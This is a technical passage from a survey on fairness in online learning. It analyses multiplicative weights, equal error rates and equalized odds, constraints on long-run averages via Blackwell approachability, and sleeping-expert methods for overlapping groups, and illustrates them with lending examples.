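Theorem 4 covers only learners whose probabilities depend only on the difference between the experts' total losses, such as multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate. It does not establish that a learner must use group membership to equalize error rates, which Blum and colleagues take it to suggest, or that separate copies are necessary, as Sun and colleagues later described them. A group-unaware learner that quickly detected each change of best expert would make few mistakes in any phase, and it would be fair on this sequence. The construction also lets the adversary decide which group arrives when, whereas in the impossibility theorems for false negative rates the groups arrive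 at random.

### Learners that adapt too well

Some learners adapt to such changes. Their guarantee compares them with the best sequence of experts that switches only a few times, which can be far better than any single expert. But Theorem 5 shows that running a separate copy of such a learner for each group can leave the groups' error rates almost 50 percentage points apart.

Suppose the first 4,000 applicants all come from A. In each round, an adaptive adversary looks at the learner's probabilities and makes the expert with the higher probability wrong and the other right. The learner's expected error rate on A is therefore at least 50%. Each expert is wrong on roughly half of A, because a no-regret learner would have beaten 50% if one expert had been clearly better.

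The other 4,000 applicants come from B. The first expert is wrong in every round until it has made as many mistakes on B as on A, and the second expert is wrong in the remaining rounds. Each expert therefore has the same error rate in both groups. Following the second expert and then switching once to the first produces no mistakes on B, so a learner that tracks the best expert makes very few. Ordinary multiplicative weights switches too late and is wrong on about half of B, which makes it fair because its error rates in the two groups are about equal.

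Blum and colleagues conclude that a fair learner should be good but not too good. But no learner could have had an error rate below 50% on A, because the adversary reacted to every decision. Equal error rates therefore require the lender to misjudge half of B when it could have been right about nearly everyone, without any benefit to A. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Theorem 5 may be a better reason to doubt the requirement of equal error rates in such cases than to prefer slower learners.

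Learners other than tracking learners can also beat the best fixed choice. Guzmán and colleagues give an example in which a learner forecasts outcomes that are 0 for the first half of the rounds and 1 for the second half. The loss is half the squared error, so the best constant forecast, 0.5, loses 0.125 per round. Replacing each loss function with a straight-line approximation, a common shortcut, lowers the learner's average loss to about 0.078 or less. The proof of Theorem 3 works for a broad family of learners that includes Hedge with a fixed or falling learning rate, but it would not work for copies of the learner in this example.

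Guzmán and colleagues also object to judging experts only at the end. After 4,000 applicants in the four-phase example, an auditor would find that the first expert was right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B. They propose requiring equal error rates after every round. Exact equality is almost impossible to maintain because, once both groups have appeared, a new applicant from A changes A's average loss unless the expert's loss on that applicant equals the average so far. They therefore suggest an approximate version and leave the details to later work. A version with a small tolerance would exclude the experts used in Theorems 4 and 5.

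### What equal error rates can hide

Theorem 3 is only as useful as the fairness notion it guarantees, equal error rates, and Blum and colleagues give an example from college admissions in which that notion fails. Two ethnic groups are equally large, and half of each is qualified. A racist organizer admits everyone from the first group and nobody from the second. The organizer is wrong about the unqualified half of the first group and the qualified half of the second, so both groups have an error rate of 50%, but the false negative rate is 0% for the first group and 100% for the second.

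A coin toss would be just as accurate, so a college that cared about accuracy would not tolerate this organizer. High accuracy limits the abuse but does not prevent it, because a group's false negative rate can be as high as e/p, where e is the error rate and p is the share of the group that is qualified. With an error rate of 10% and 20% of each group qualified, a college could reject half of one group's qualified applicants and none of the other's.

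Something similar happens without a racist organizer. Sun and colleagues ran a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each group in the COMPAS data, using five standard classifiers as experts. The groups' overall error rates differed by less than 2 percentage points, but their false positive rates differed by 19 points and their false negative rates by 26.

Blum and colleagues recommend equal error rates for speech recognition, recommender systems and online advertising, where one mistake is about as bad as another. *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026) also treats the error-rate gap as a compact measure for auditing systems in use, and suggests equal opportunity or equalized odds where the kind of mistake matters.

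Average signed errors can hide even more, because overestimates for some members of a group can cancel underestimates for others. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) describes a method that keeps a correction for each group and, after each prediction, moves it a small step against the latest error. Each group's average signed error then approaches zero as long as its correction stays bounded.

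### Equalized odds when arrivals are independent

Sun and colleagues return to equalized odds and instead drop the assumption that an adversary chooses the data. Their algorithm, G-FORCE, keeps a copy of multiplicative weights for each combination of group and outcome. The paper's introduction mentions shifting distributions, but the algorithm's guarantees hold only for independent draws from one fixed distribution, so they do not contradict the impossibility theorems.

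Let q be the probability that G-FORCE uses the copy trained on repayers. If the applicant defaults, that copy usually errs more often than the copy trained on defaulters. Sun and colleagues call this difference the cross-instance cost. Each group's false positive rate is roughly the correct copy's error rate plus q times this cost, and its false negative rate depends on 1 − q in the same way. The algorithm estimates the costs as it runs and picks q for each group to balance the two fairness gaps against regret.

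The total loss is at most (1 + η)L\* + 4(ln d)/η plus the accumulated cross-instance costs. Those costs can grow in proportion to T, so the bound does not make G-FORCE a no-regret learner in general. If the values of q balance the costs between groups, the bound on the gap in false negative rates is

(1 + η − γ)r + (1 + η)ε, where γ = ln(1 − η) / ln(1 − η(1 + η))

Here r is the best expert's false negative rate and ε is the largest gap among the experts. At the experiments' learning rate of 0.35, the bound is about 0.68r + 1.35ε. On the Adult income data, the second term alone is about 29 points but the observed gap was 8, so the bound is very loose.

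On COMPAS, with 1,584 people arriving online, G-FORCE had a gap in false positive rates of 18 points, compared with 20 for one copy per group, and a gap in false negative rates of 25 points, compared with 27. On German Credit, with only 300 people, G-FORCE reduced the false positive gap from 40 points to 32 and the false negative gap from 21 to 18.

The remaining unfairness can sometimes be avoided. In the simulation with four experts, each perfect on one combination of group and outcome, G-FORCE still left gaps of just under 20 points. If the learner always used the copies trained on positives, each group would soon have an expert that never rejected its positives and accepted half of its negatives, and both gaps would disappear. The error rate would be 17%, compared with 15% for one copy per group and 18.5% for the best single expert. So on these data, a learner can satisfy equalized odds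 and have no regret.

In another run, 60% of group B were positive instead of 30%. One copy per group then had gaps of only about 2 points, and G-FORCE did slightly worse, with gaps of 3 to 5 points.

### Recent work on data streams

*Continuous Fair SMOTE* (2025) presents a learner for streams in which one outcome is rare. In experiments, it had relatively good equalized-odds scores on Adult and on census data. The comparison also shows that equal false positive rates can be misleading. FAHT, an older fairness-aware method, scored well on this measure largely because it mostly predicted the negative majority, so false positives were rare in both groups.

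Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, do prove bounds, again for independent arrivals. They have in mind a hospital that wants to settle on one of several models for predicting readmissions. It queries only one model per patient and may learn the outcome much later. For each model, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over its accuracy and over its rate of positive predictions in each group. It draws a value from each distribution and picks the model with the highest score:

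accuracy − λ × (fairness gap) − (cost of a query)

The user sets λ, the weight on fairness. The basic version uses the gap in demographic parity. For equalized odds, the algorithm keeps separate estimates for each combination of group and outcome, and updates them only when the outcome arrives.

Fairness slows learning here but does not prevent it. The main fairness term in the regret bound is proportional to λ/√π, where π is the smaller group's share of arrivals, so it is about 2.2 times as large when that share is 10% as when it is 50%. But regret compares the algorithm with the best-scoring model, which may be unfair. If every available model has a large gap, or if λ is small, the hospital can have low regret and still settle on an unfair model.

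## A general test for whether a group constraint can be met

Each theorem so far concerns a single fairness notion. A more general approach treats fairness as a constraint on long-run averages and asks when a learner can satisfy it while pursuing another goal, such as low regret. In *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) studied average constraints that need not involve fairness. They proved that a learner facing an adversary cannot, in general, do as well as the best fixed action that would have met the constraint in hindsight.

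### A constraint on the average

Their counterexample has two actions; call them bold and cautious. In each round, the adversary makes the round good or bad while the learner picks an action. The learner then receives a reward and a penalty:

| | Good round | Bad round |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty 1 |
| Cautious | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

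The average penalty must not exceed zero in the long run. The bold action always earns more, but in bad rounds it adds a penalty that the learner has to offset in other rounds. If at least half of the rounds are good, a learner could take the bold action every time, earn 1 per round and still meet the constraint. If every round is bad, it can take the bold action only half the time, and it earns 0 on average.

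The adversary makes every round bad until the learner's overall share of bold actions falls to 75%. The share has to fall eventually, because a learner that stayed above 75% would have an average penalty above 0.5 forever. The adversary then makes rounds good until half of all rounds are good, and starts again.

Suppose the share reaches 75% after 1,000 bad rounds, so that 1,000 good rounds follow. Even if the learner is bold in all the good rounds, it earns 750 − 250 + 1,000 = 1,500, or 0.75 per round. Being bold throughout would have earned 1 per round with an average penalty of zero. At the end of every later cycle, the learner has been bold in at most 7/8 of all rounds, so its average reward is at least 1/8 too low. As in the slump that Blum and colleagues use, the learner cannot tell whether the bad rounds will end.

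Mannor and colleagues also found a weaker benchmark that a learner can always match, provided it always has some way to meet the constraint. One can split the record into parts, each with its own mix of good and bad rounds, and for each part find the best fixed mixture of actions that meets the constraint within that part alone. The benchmark is the lowest average reward that any such split gives, formally the closed convex hull of the reward in hindsight. In the example, the worst split separates the good rounds, which yield 1, from the bad rounds, which yield 0, so the benchmark is 0.5 instead of 1.

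With a single constraint, no higher continuous benchmark is attainable. The proof holds even if the learner knows the adversary's plan in advance, because the learner has to meet the constraint at the end of each long stretch, while the best action in hindsight only has to meet it over the whole record. In the example, a learner that was bold throughout the first 1,000 rounds would have an average penalty of 1 at the end of them.

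The learner can attain the original benchmark if the penalties depend only on the learner's actions, or only on the adversary's. When groups arrive at random, the penalties for demographic parity depend only on the learner's actions, because approval rates don't depend on who repays.

### Steering an average payoff

The proof that the weaker benchmark is attainable uses approachability, a theory that Blackwell introduced in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956). In Blackwell's games, each round produces a list of numbers instead of a single payoff. For a lender, the list might contain its regret against each expert and the approvals it has given to each group. The learner wants the average of these lists to end up in a target set, the set of all acceptable averages. The set is approachable if the learner can make the average's distance from it go to zero, whatever the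 adversary does.

*Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives a small example. The learner picks a number x between 0 and 1 while the adversary simultaneously picks a number y in the same range. The payoff is the pair (x, y), and the target is the set of pairs with x = y. The learner cannot guarantee a match in a single round, but it can bring the average payoff close to the target over many rounds by copying the adversary's previous number. The two totals then differ only by the learner's first number minus the adversary's last, so after T rounds the averages differ by at most 1/T.

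Blackwell's theorem generalizes this. A closed, convex target set is approachable exactly when, for every mixed strategy of the adversary, the learner has a reply whose expected payoff lies in the set. (A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.) This condition lets the learner reply after seeing the adversary's mixed strategy. The learner can't do that in the actual game, but the theorem shows that it can still make its average payoff approach the set in the long run.

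If the current average payoff lies outside the target, the learner finds the nearest point of the target and draws a boundary through it, perpendicular to the line joining the two points. Because the target is convex, all of it lies on the other side of the boundary from the average. The learner then chooses a mixed action whose expected payoff falls on the target's side, whatever the adversary does. Such an action exists because only one number matters here, the payoff's position along the direction perpendicular to the boundary. In games with a single number as payoff, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that moving first is no disadvantage.

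Let d_t be the distance from the target after t rounds, and let K be a bound on the squared distance between any one payoff and the point the learner aims at. Expanding the square gives, in expectation,

(t + 1)² d²_{t+1} ≤ t² d²_t + K

So t²d²_t grows by at most K per round, which means d_t is at most about √(K/t). With K = 1, the average is typically within 0.01 of the target after 10,000 rounds.

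If the adversary has a strategy for which no response by the learner gives a payoff in the target set, it can repeat that strategy in every round and keep the learner's average payoff a fixed distance from the set.

Ordinary no-regret learning fits this scheme. The payoff is a list of the learner's reward minus the reward of each fixed action, and the target is the set of lists with no negative entries. The condition holds because a learner that knew the adversary's mixed strategy could play the best action against it. Conversely, Abernethy and colleagues show that any no-regret algorithm for online linear optimization, a broad class of learning problems, can be converted into an algorithm for approachability.

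The test requires a convex target set. In the game with good and bad rounds, a learner that knew the share of bad rounds could reply with the best permitted action, so the reply condition holds for the benchmark in hindsight. But an online learner cannot achieve that benchmark, because the corresponding target set is not convex.

Equal false negative rates have the same defect when the adversary controls who repays. Suppose a lender first rejects all 1,000 repayers from group A and all 100 from group B, and later approves all 100 from A and all 1,000 from B. The rates are equal in each period, 100% in the first and 0% in the second, but over both periods they are 91% for A and 9% for B. Combining two acceptable averages has produced an unacceptable one, so the set of acceptable averages is not convex.

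### The test

Chzhen and colleagues adapt approachability to fairness. In their setting, each applicant's features and group come from a fixed distribution unknown to the learner. The learner sees only the features when it decides, and observes its payoff and the applicant's group afterwards. The adversary, which they call Nature, chooses the outcome at the same time as the learner decides. It always sees the features, and in one version it also sees the group. The adversary therefore controls whether people repay, but not who arrives or when.

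Let q be a rule by which the adversary sets outcome probabilities, and p a rule by which the learner sets the probabilities of its actions from the features. The payoff m combines everything that matters for the goal and for the fairness constraint, and C is the set of averages that satisfy both. If C is closed and convex, the goal and the constraint are compatible exactly when

for every q there is a p such that E[m(p, q, x, s)] lies in C

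where the expectation is over applicants with features x and group s. A question about learning over time thus becomes a question about a single round in which the learner already knows both the population and the adversary's rule.

If the test fails, the adversary can use one rule q throughout, and the learner stays a fixed distance from the target. The outcomes are then independent draws from one distribution, so the order of arrivals doesn't cause the failure, and a batch learner with unlimited data would also miss the target. In the impossibility theorems of Blum and colleagues, by contrast, the difficulty disappears when the distribution stays fixed.

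If the test succeeds, the learner can steer as Blackwell described, using an estimate of the population in place of the true distribution. Chzhen and colleagues measure the error of the estimate by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. They require that

Σₜ (1/t) √E[TV²(estimate after t rounds, truth)]

be finite. This is a mild requirement, since it is enough for the expected squared error to fall as slowly as 1/(ln t)³. When there are finitely many possible feature values, the observed frequencies have a squared error of order 1/t.

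In practice, the speed of estimation matters more than whether the sum is finite, because the estimation error is part of the bound on the distance from the target. For a single continuous feature, Chzhen and colleagues mention an error of order T^(−1/5), which is about 0.1 after 100,000 applicants, ignoring constants. Estimating a distribution over dozens of features is much harder, so a lender could pass the test and still wait too long for the guarantee to be useful.

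### Three applications

Calibration and demographic parity, which here means that both groups have the same average forecast, are compatible if calibration only has to hold for the population as a whole. A learner that knew the adversary's rule could give everyone the same forecast, equal to the overall repayment rate. If half of group A and a fifth of an equally large group B repay, everyone gets a forecast of 35%, and 35% do repay. These forecasts satisfy both requirements, but they do not help the lender choose between applicants, and they are off by 15 points for each group.

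No-regret learning within each group requires the lender to do about as well on A as the best fixed action for A, and likewise for B. If the lender could see the group, it could run a separate algorithm for each. When the group is hidden, Chzhen and colleagues find only two favourable cases. In one, the group does not affect payoffs and the adversary cannot see it. In the other, the group can be inferred from the features because no feature value occurs in both groups.

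Outside these cases, the adversary may be able to make the groups' interests conflict. Suppose it sees each person's group and makes everyone in A default and everyone in B repay. Rejecting all of A and approving all of B would make no mistakes, but where the groups' features overlap, any decision is wrong for one group. If the total variation distance between the groups' features is 0.4, the overlap is 0.6, so the groups' average regrets add up to at least 0.6 and one of them is at least 0.3. The adversary does not need to see the group if the payoffs depend on it, as with a treatment that helps one group and harms the other.

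These counterexamples don't rule out success on other problems. For example, if approving everyone were best for both groups, hiding group membership would do no harm.

The last application combines ordinary no-regret learning with equal average payoffs across groups. When payoffs depend only on whether a decision is correct, this means equal error rates. Suppose an adversary, using only applicants' features, makes those whose features are more common in A always default and everyone else default with probability 0.55. Rejecting is the best decision for every applicant, so a no-regret lender must reject almost everyone. Those rejections are never wrong for the applicants who always default, but are wrong for 45% of the others. If the total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions is 0.4, their error rates differ by 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18.

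Chzhen and colleagues also reproduce Blum and colleagues' positive result on equalized error rates, for a learner that sees the group, by assuming that every fixed action is nearly fair on its own. They call this assumption heavy and of limited interest. It cannot hold for plain approval decisions if the adversary sees the group, because when all of A repays and all of B defaults, approving everyone gives an error rate of 0 in A and 1 in B.

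### The price of calibration within each group

If forecasts must be calibrated within each group, demographic parity has a price, and the test can be used to compute it. Let t be the total variation distance between the two groups' features. The average forecasts for the groups can never differ by more than t, because the learner forecasts from features alone. Suppose that a regulator allows a fraction τ of this maximum, so that the permitted disparity is τt. Chzhen and colleagues prove that the smallest calibration error a learner can guarantee is

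(1 − τ)t if the adversary cannot see the group

1 − τt if it can

up to a rounding error of 1/N when forecasts come from a grid of N values. The calibration error here is the sum of the two groups' errors, so an error of 0.8 could mean that forecasts are off by 0.4 in each group. With t = 0.4, the trade-off looks like this:

| Permitted disparity | Error if the group is hidden from the adversary | Error if the adversary sees the group |
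|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 (no real limit) | 0 | 0.6 |

When the adversary cannot see the group, it does the most damage by letting people repay exactly when their features are more common in B, which makes the groups' repayment rates differ by 0.4. A group's calibration error is at least the difference between its average forecast and its repayment rate. So if the average forecasts can differ by at most 0.2, the two groups' calibration errors must add up to at least 0.2.

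The learner can achieve this figure against any rule the adversary uses by tossing a fair coin for each applicant. On heads, it forecasts the probability of repayment given the applicant's features. These forecasts are calibrated in both groups because people with the same features are equally likely to repay in either group. On tails, it forecasts A's overall repayment rate, whoever the applicant is. This rate is correct for A and off by at most 0.4 for B. Because the learner uses it half the time, it adds at most 0.2 to B's error.

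When the adversary can see the group, it can let all of A repay and none of B. Every forecast is then too low for members of A and too high for members of B, so no errors cancel within a group. The total error is

(1 − average forecast for A) + average forecast for B

which equals 1 minus the difference between the two averages. With a permitted difference of 0.2, this is at least 0.8. The learner can guarantee that much by tossing the same coin, forecasting 50% on tails and, on heads, the repayment probability in whichever group is more common among people with the applicant's features.

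The two columns of the table therefore differ mainly because the features can omit information about repayment, not because of demographic parity. If the adversary sees the group, repayment may depend on it in ways that the features do not capture, for example because employers dismiss members of one group first in a recession. In that case, the error is still 0.6 without the parity constraint. A lender in this position would gain more from seeing the group, or from features that reveal it, than from a looser parity rule. If the adversary cannot see the group, the features contain everything relevant to repayment, and the parity constraint causes all of the error.

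These figures are worst cases, and real borrowers are unlikely to produce them. The learner also has to estimate t and the groups' shares of the population, because the target set depends on them. Chzhen and colleagues handle this by re-estimating the target after 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. They derive the trade-off only for two groups.

### Later work on long-run constraints

Most later research has kept the adversary and weakened the benchmark. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) recounts that the result of Mannor and colleagues led researchers to compare the learner only with actions that satisfy the constraint in every round. In the game with good and bad rounds, the best mixture that keeps the expected penalty at or below zero in every round is to be bold half the time. When half the rounds are bad, this mixture earns 0.25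 per round, compared with 1 for the original benchmark and 0.5 for the convex hull.

In *Cautious regret minimization*, Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019) proposed a compromise that requires the comparison action to stay within budget over windows of a fixed length K. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) instead limits the learner's largest overspend over any interval, and studies the case where the learner observes the constraints only with noise.

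*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) describes another option, aiming for only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward, where ρ is the margin by which some strategy satisfies all the constraints. This is not much use for fairness. If two groups' approval rates may differ by at most 0.05 in either direction, no strategy can have a margin above 0.05, so the guaranteed fraction is below 5%.

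The result again depends on the order of the data. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) studies a setting where an adversary chooses the data, but the data are shuffled before the learner sees them. Regret under long-run constraints is then comparable to regret with independent draws. If 1,000 good and 1,000 bad rounds arrive in random order, a bold learner's average penalty soon settles close to zero, and its total penalty never grows large.

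*Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025) gives a simple method with strong guarantees against the every-round benchmark. A forecaster publishes predictions for many decision makers, who may have different aims and constraints. Each decision maker permanently discards any action that would have violated one of its constraints in an earlier round, then picks the best remaining action as if the prediction were correct. An action can violate a constraint only once before the decision maker discards it, so the total violation is at most the number of actions, however long the process runs. Actions that never violate a constraint remain available, and regret against them is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

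This benchmark suits a budget better than it suits demographic parity. When applicants arrive one at a time, every approval favours one group in that round. Approving everyone satisfies demographic parity perfectly over time, but a lender using this method would discard that policy after the first applicant and reject everyone from then on. "Hard" constraint violation, which *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) describes as often the standard in work on adversarial constraints, creates a similar problem. This measure adds up violations without letting later rounds cancel earlier ones, whereas a group average depends on such cancellation.

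Bechavod and colleagues also offer a more suitable version, which compares the learner with actions that satisfy the constraint in expectation in every round, under the distribution from which the adversary draws that round. If groups arrive at random in fixed proportions, approving everyone is now one of these actions. The learner discards an action only when its accumulated violation passes a threshold. The total violation may grow like √T, up to logarithmic factors, so the average violation still goes to zero.

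Both versions extend to overlapping subsets of rounds, such as all applicants under 30 and all applicants from one city, with a separate benchmark for each. The version with expected constraints then needs a more complex rule for discarding actions. An action may look acceptable across all applicants under 30, because slack in some rounds offsets violations in others, but still accumulate a large violation among those who live in the city.

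## Overlapping groups that each want their own best predictor

A lender's applicants usually belong to several groups, such as women, people under 30 and residents of one city. Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, ask whether a learner can serve every such group about as well as the best available rule for that group. They prove that one natural way of scoring mistakes can make this impossible, even with a fixed data set. If the score is the number of mistakes, an online learner can achieve this goal on any sequence of applicants.

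### Good treatment instead of equal treatment

Most of the group requirements discussed so far compare groups with each other, which leaves them open to the levelling-down objection. Blum and Lykouris give a medical example, where equality could mean giving the majority worse treatment on purpose because there is too little data to treat a minority well. They propose to compare each group with what was achievable for that group. A rule is unfair to group g if another available rule does significantly better on g's members. Over time, this becomes a regret for each group:

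Regret(g) = Σ Lₜ − min over f in F(g) of Σ ℓₜ(f), summed over the rounds in which a member of g arrives

F(g) is the set of experts available for g, and it can include rules that the group proposes. If Regret(g) grows more slowly than the number of g's members, the group would gain almost nothing by running its own lending agency with the same rules.

This notion suits decisions where accuracy is in the applicant's interest. A student who would fail an honors class is better off outside it, and a loan can hurt a borrower who can't repay. The notion suits criminal risk scores less well, because defendants want low scores whether or not they are accurate. It also permits large gaps between groups. If the best available rule misclassifies 5% of group A and 30% of group B, a learner with those error rates counts as fair under this notion. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC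 Learnability*, warn that a decision-maker could discriminate by offering only bad rules for a group, or by deleting the features that define the group. Letting groups propose rules helps against the first tactic but not the second.

### Two groups that no common rule can serve

In Theorem 5.1 of Blum and Lykouris, each group wants the lowest possible average of its false positive and false negative rates. Take two groups of 100 people who share 20 members:

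| | Only in A | In both | Only in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Would default | 0 | 10 | 80 |

Outcomes in the overlap are coin flips, so no feature helps to predict them.

A's expert approves the 80 people only in A and rejects the 20 in the overlap. It rejects 10 of A's 90 repayers and approves none of A's 10 defaulters. Its false negative rate is 1/9 and its false positive rate is 0, which gives a score of 1/18. B's expert rejects the 80 people only in B and approves the overlap. It approves 10 of B's 90 defaulters and rejects none of B's 10 repayers, so it also scores 1/18.

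A common rule has to do something about the overlap. Suppose it approves people there with probability p and is right about everyone else. The scores are then

A: ½ · [p + (1 − p)/9] = (1 + 8p)/18

B: ½ · [(1 − p) + p/9] = (9 − 8p)/18

They add up to 10/18, so one group always scores 5/18 or worse, five times its own expert's score. Blum and Lykouris state the slightly weaker bound of 1/4 because they count only the larger of the two error rates.

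The online learner fails here because the rule it is supposed to find does not exist, so even a lender that knew the whole population in advance would face the same choice. In the theorems about false negative rates and the order of arrivals, by contrast, a lender that knew what was coming could have been both fair and accurate. The proof requires the groups to overlap, because if they were disjoint, the lender could use each group's expert for that group.

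The groups' interests conflict because the same mistake changes their error rates by different amounts. Rejecting a repayer in the overlap adds 1/90 to A's false negative rate but 1/10 to B's. Approving a defaulter there adds 1/10 to A's false positive rate but 1/90 to B's. In general, the best rule for a group under this score approves people whose chance of repaying exceeds the group's base rate. The base rate is 90% in A and 10% in B, so the best rule for A rejects a person with a 50% chance of repaying, while the best rule for B approves them. Blum and Lykouris note that the conflict also arises when the score is the larger of the two error rates, or any fixed weighting that counts both, although a very lopsided weighting requires an overlap smaller than 20%.

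### Why counting mistakes removes the conflict

If each group cares only about its number of mistakes, a mistake about a shared member counts once in each group that person belongs to. In the example, the lender is wrong about 10 of the 20 people in the overlap on average, whatever it predicts for them. Each group's own expert also makes 10 mistakes, so a rule that is right about everyone else matches both experts on average. More generally, the prediction most likely to be right about a person is the best one for every group that person belongs to.

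Rothblum and Yona turn this observation into a test of whether a loss allows one rule to serve any collection of overlapping groups. Assuming that each person, taken alone, has a unique best prediction, they prove that a loss passes exactly when the best prediction for a person depends only on that person's features and chance of a positive outcome. A loss that fails can make it impossible to serve every group. For example, if the groups are each person alone plus the whole population, and the population does better under a rule that is not best for some individual, no rule can satisfy all these groups.

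Calibration passes the test even though it is not an average of individual losses, but a loss that combines accuracy with individual fairness can fail the test. Suppose groups S and T overlap, everyone in the overlap repays, and everyone else in S defaults, but all members of S are identical under the similarity metric. If the loss puts enough weight on similar treatment, the loss on S is lowest when the lender rejects all of S, while the loss on T is lowest when the lender approves the overlap.

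### Sleeping experts

Even if a common rule exists, the learner still has to find it. With disjoint groups, it could run a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each group. With overlapping groups, the copies may make different predictions for the same applicant. Blum and Lykouris resolve this with sleeping experts, a method from the 1990s for combining experts that make predictions only in some rounds. They create one expert for each pair of a rule and a group, and that expert is active only when a member of the group arrives.

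In a simple version, all N experts start with weight 1. The learner follows an awake expert with probability proportional to its weight, and then updates the awake experts:

w(h) ← w(h) · exp(ε(Lₜ − ℓₜ(h)) − ε²)

Sleeping experts keep their weights. An awake expert gains weight if it did sufficiently better than the learner. Since the learner's loss Lₜ is the weighted average of the awake experts' losses, the terms in ε cancel out across those experts, and the −ε² makes up for the remainder. The total weight therefore never rises above N, and no single weight can exceed the total. If expert h has been awake T(h) times, this means that exp(ε · Regret(h) − ε²T(h)) ≤ N, or

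Regret(h) ≤ (ln N)/ε + εT(h)

where Regret(h) is the learner's excess loss over h in the rounds when h was awake. The bound holds for all experts at once, including the one that pairs group g with its best rule, whose regret is exactly Regret(g). If ε suits the size of the group, the bound is 2√(T(g) ln N). For groups of different sizes, Blum and Lykouris use an algorithm called AdaNormalHedge, which needs no ε and has regret of order √(T(g) log N) for every group. They can also add experts along the way, for example when a group discovers a better rule.

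Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* with a population of 3,000 applicants. Of these, 1,000 belong only to group A, 1,000 to both A and B, and 1,000 only to B. Half of the applicants only in A repay, two-thirds of those in both groups repay, and none of those only in B repay. The only available rules are to approve everyone or to reject everyone.

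| Rule | Mistakes in A | Mistakes in B |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 833 | 1,333 |
| Reject everyone | 1,167 | 667 |
| Approve A, reject the rest | 833 | 333 |

A's best available rule is to approve and B's is to reject, so the two rules conflict on the overlap. With four sleeping experts, the lender makes at most about 105 more than 833 mistakes in A and at most about 105 more than 667 in B. Whatever it does, it misjudges 500 of the applicants who are only in A, so it can meet A's bound only by approving most of the overlap, which is also better for B. With a hundred times as many applicants, it could reject at most about 3% of the overlap and still meet A's bound.

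The lender has to see group membership to know which experts are awake. Chzhen and colleagues showed that a learner without this information may have linear regret for some group.

### When a group gains by hiding a rule

In the last example, the learner is guaranteed to make at most about 667 mistakes plus regret on B, although 333 are achievable. The learner is compared only with the best single rule for each group, and a combination of rules can do much better. Blum and Lykouris show that, as a result, a group can sometimes do better by withholding a rule from the lender.

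Suppose there are 10,000 applicants. Group B contains all of them and group S contains every second one. Three experts are available, with these losses per applicant:

| Expert | On members of S | On everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | 1 | 0 |
| S's rule | 0.2 | asleep |
| B's rule | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If B hides its rule, the learner soon follows S's rule on S and the general rule on everyone else, for a total loss of about 1,000. If B reveals its rule, the loss is at least about 1,500.

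The reason lies in how AdaNormalHedge sets weights. For each expert it tracks R, the learner's regret against that expert so far, and C, the sum of the absolute changes in R. The weight is

w = ½ · [Φ(R + 1, C + 1) − Φ(R − 1, C + 1)], where Φ(R, C) = exp(max(0, R)²/(3C))

This is zero once R falls to −1. The general rule does so badly on S that its weight drops to zero and stays there, even though it is perfect on everyone else. When B's rule is hidden, the general rule is the only expert awake outside S, so the learner follows it despite its zero weight. When B's rule is revealed, the learner follows B's rule outside S, or picks at random between the two if both have weight zero. Either way, it uses B's rule on at least half of those applicants. The regret guarantee still holds because it only limits the learner's loss to about the 2,000 that B's rule alone would lose.

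Running a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each combination of group memberships solves the problem. With a fixed learning rate, each copy does about as well as its best expert and no better, so removing an expert cannot help. But 20 overlapping groups can produce more than a million combinations, each needing its own copy. The negative result covers AdaNormalHedge and similar algorithms that keep one weight per expert. Blum and Lykouris leave open whether an efficient algorithm could avoid it.

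Splitting people by their exact memberships also leaves less data for each part. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026) prove in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* that, for independent data, this approach does poorly when there are many groups. With sleeping experts, the error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups, and no method can improve on that rate in general. Splitting may still be better when there are few groups. In the experiments of *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (2026), a method that fits each intersection had the lowest regret, whereas simpler group-based heuristics can have linear regret for a group.

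### Learning only from approved applicants

To handle one-sided feedback, Blum and Lykouris study a harsher model in which the learner must incur a loss of 1, the largest possible, each time it observes an outcome. A lender can simulate this by approving an applicant whenever the algorithm would request the outcome. Blum and Lykouris give three methods, each with a different weakness. In the bounds, n is the number of groups, and constants and a factor of √(log N) are omitted.

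| Method | Regret for group g | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A separate learner for each combination of memberships | 2^(n/3) · T(g)^(2/3) | Exponential in the number of groups |
| Sleeping experts, with one random outcome per T^(1/3) applicants | T^(1/6) · T(g)^(1/2) | Weak for small groups |
| Sleeping experts, with phases that adapt to group sizes | n · T(g)^(3/4) | Slower as the group grows |

The first method's exponential factor is a worst case. Three age bands and two sexes make five groups but only six combinations, not 32. With a million applicants, the second method's bound is about 1,000 for a group of 10,000 people, but for a group of 100 it is 100, which guarantees nothing. The third method fixes both weaknesses in theory, but if we ignore the omitted factors, its bound is both meaningful and the best of the three only with at least 17 groups and more than 500 trillion applicants.

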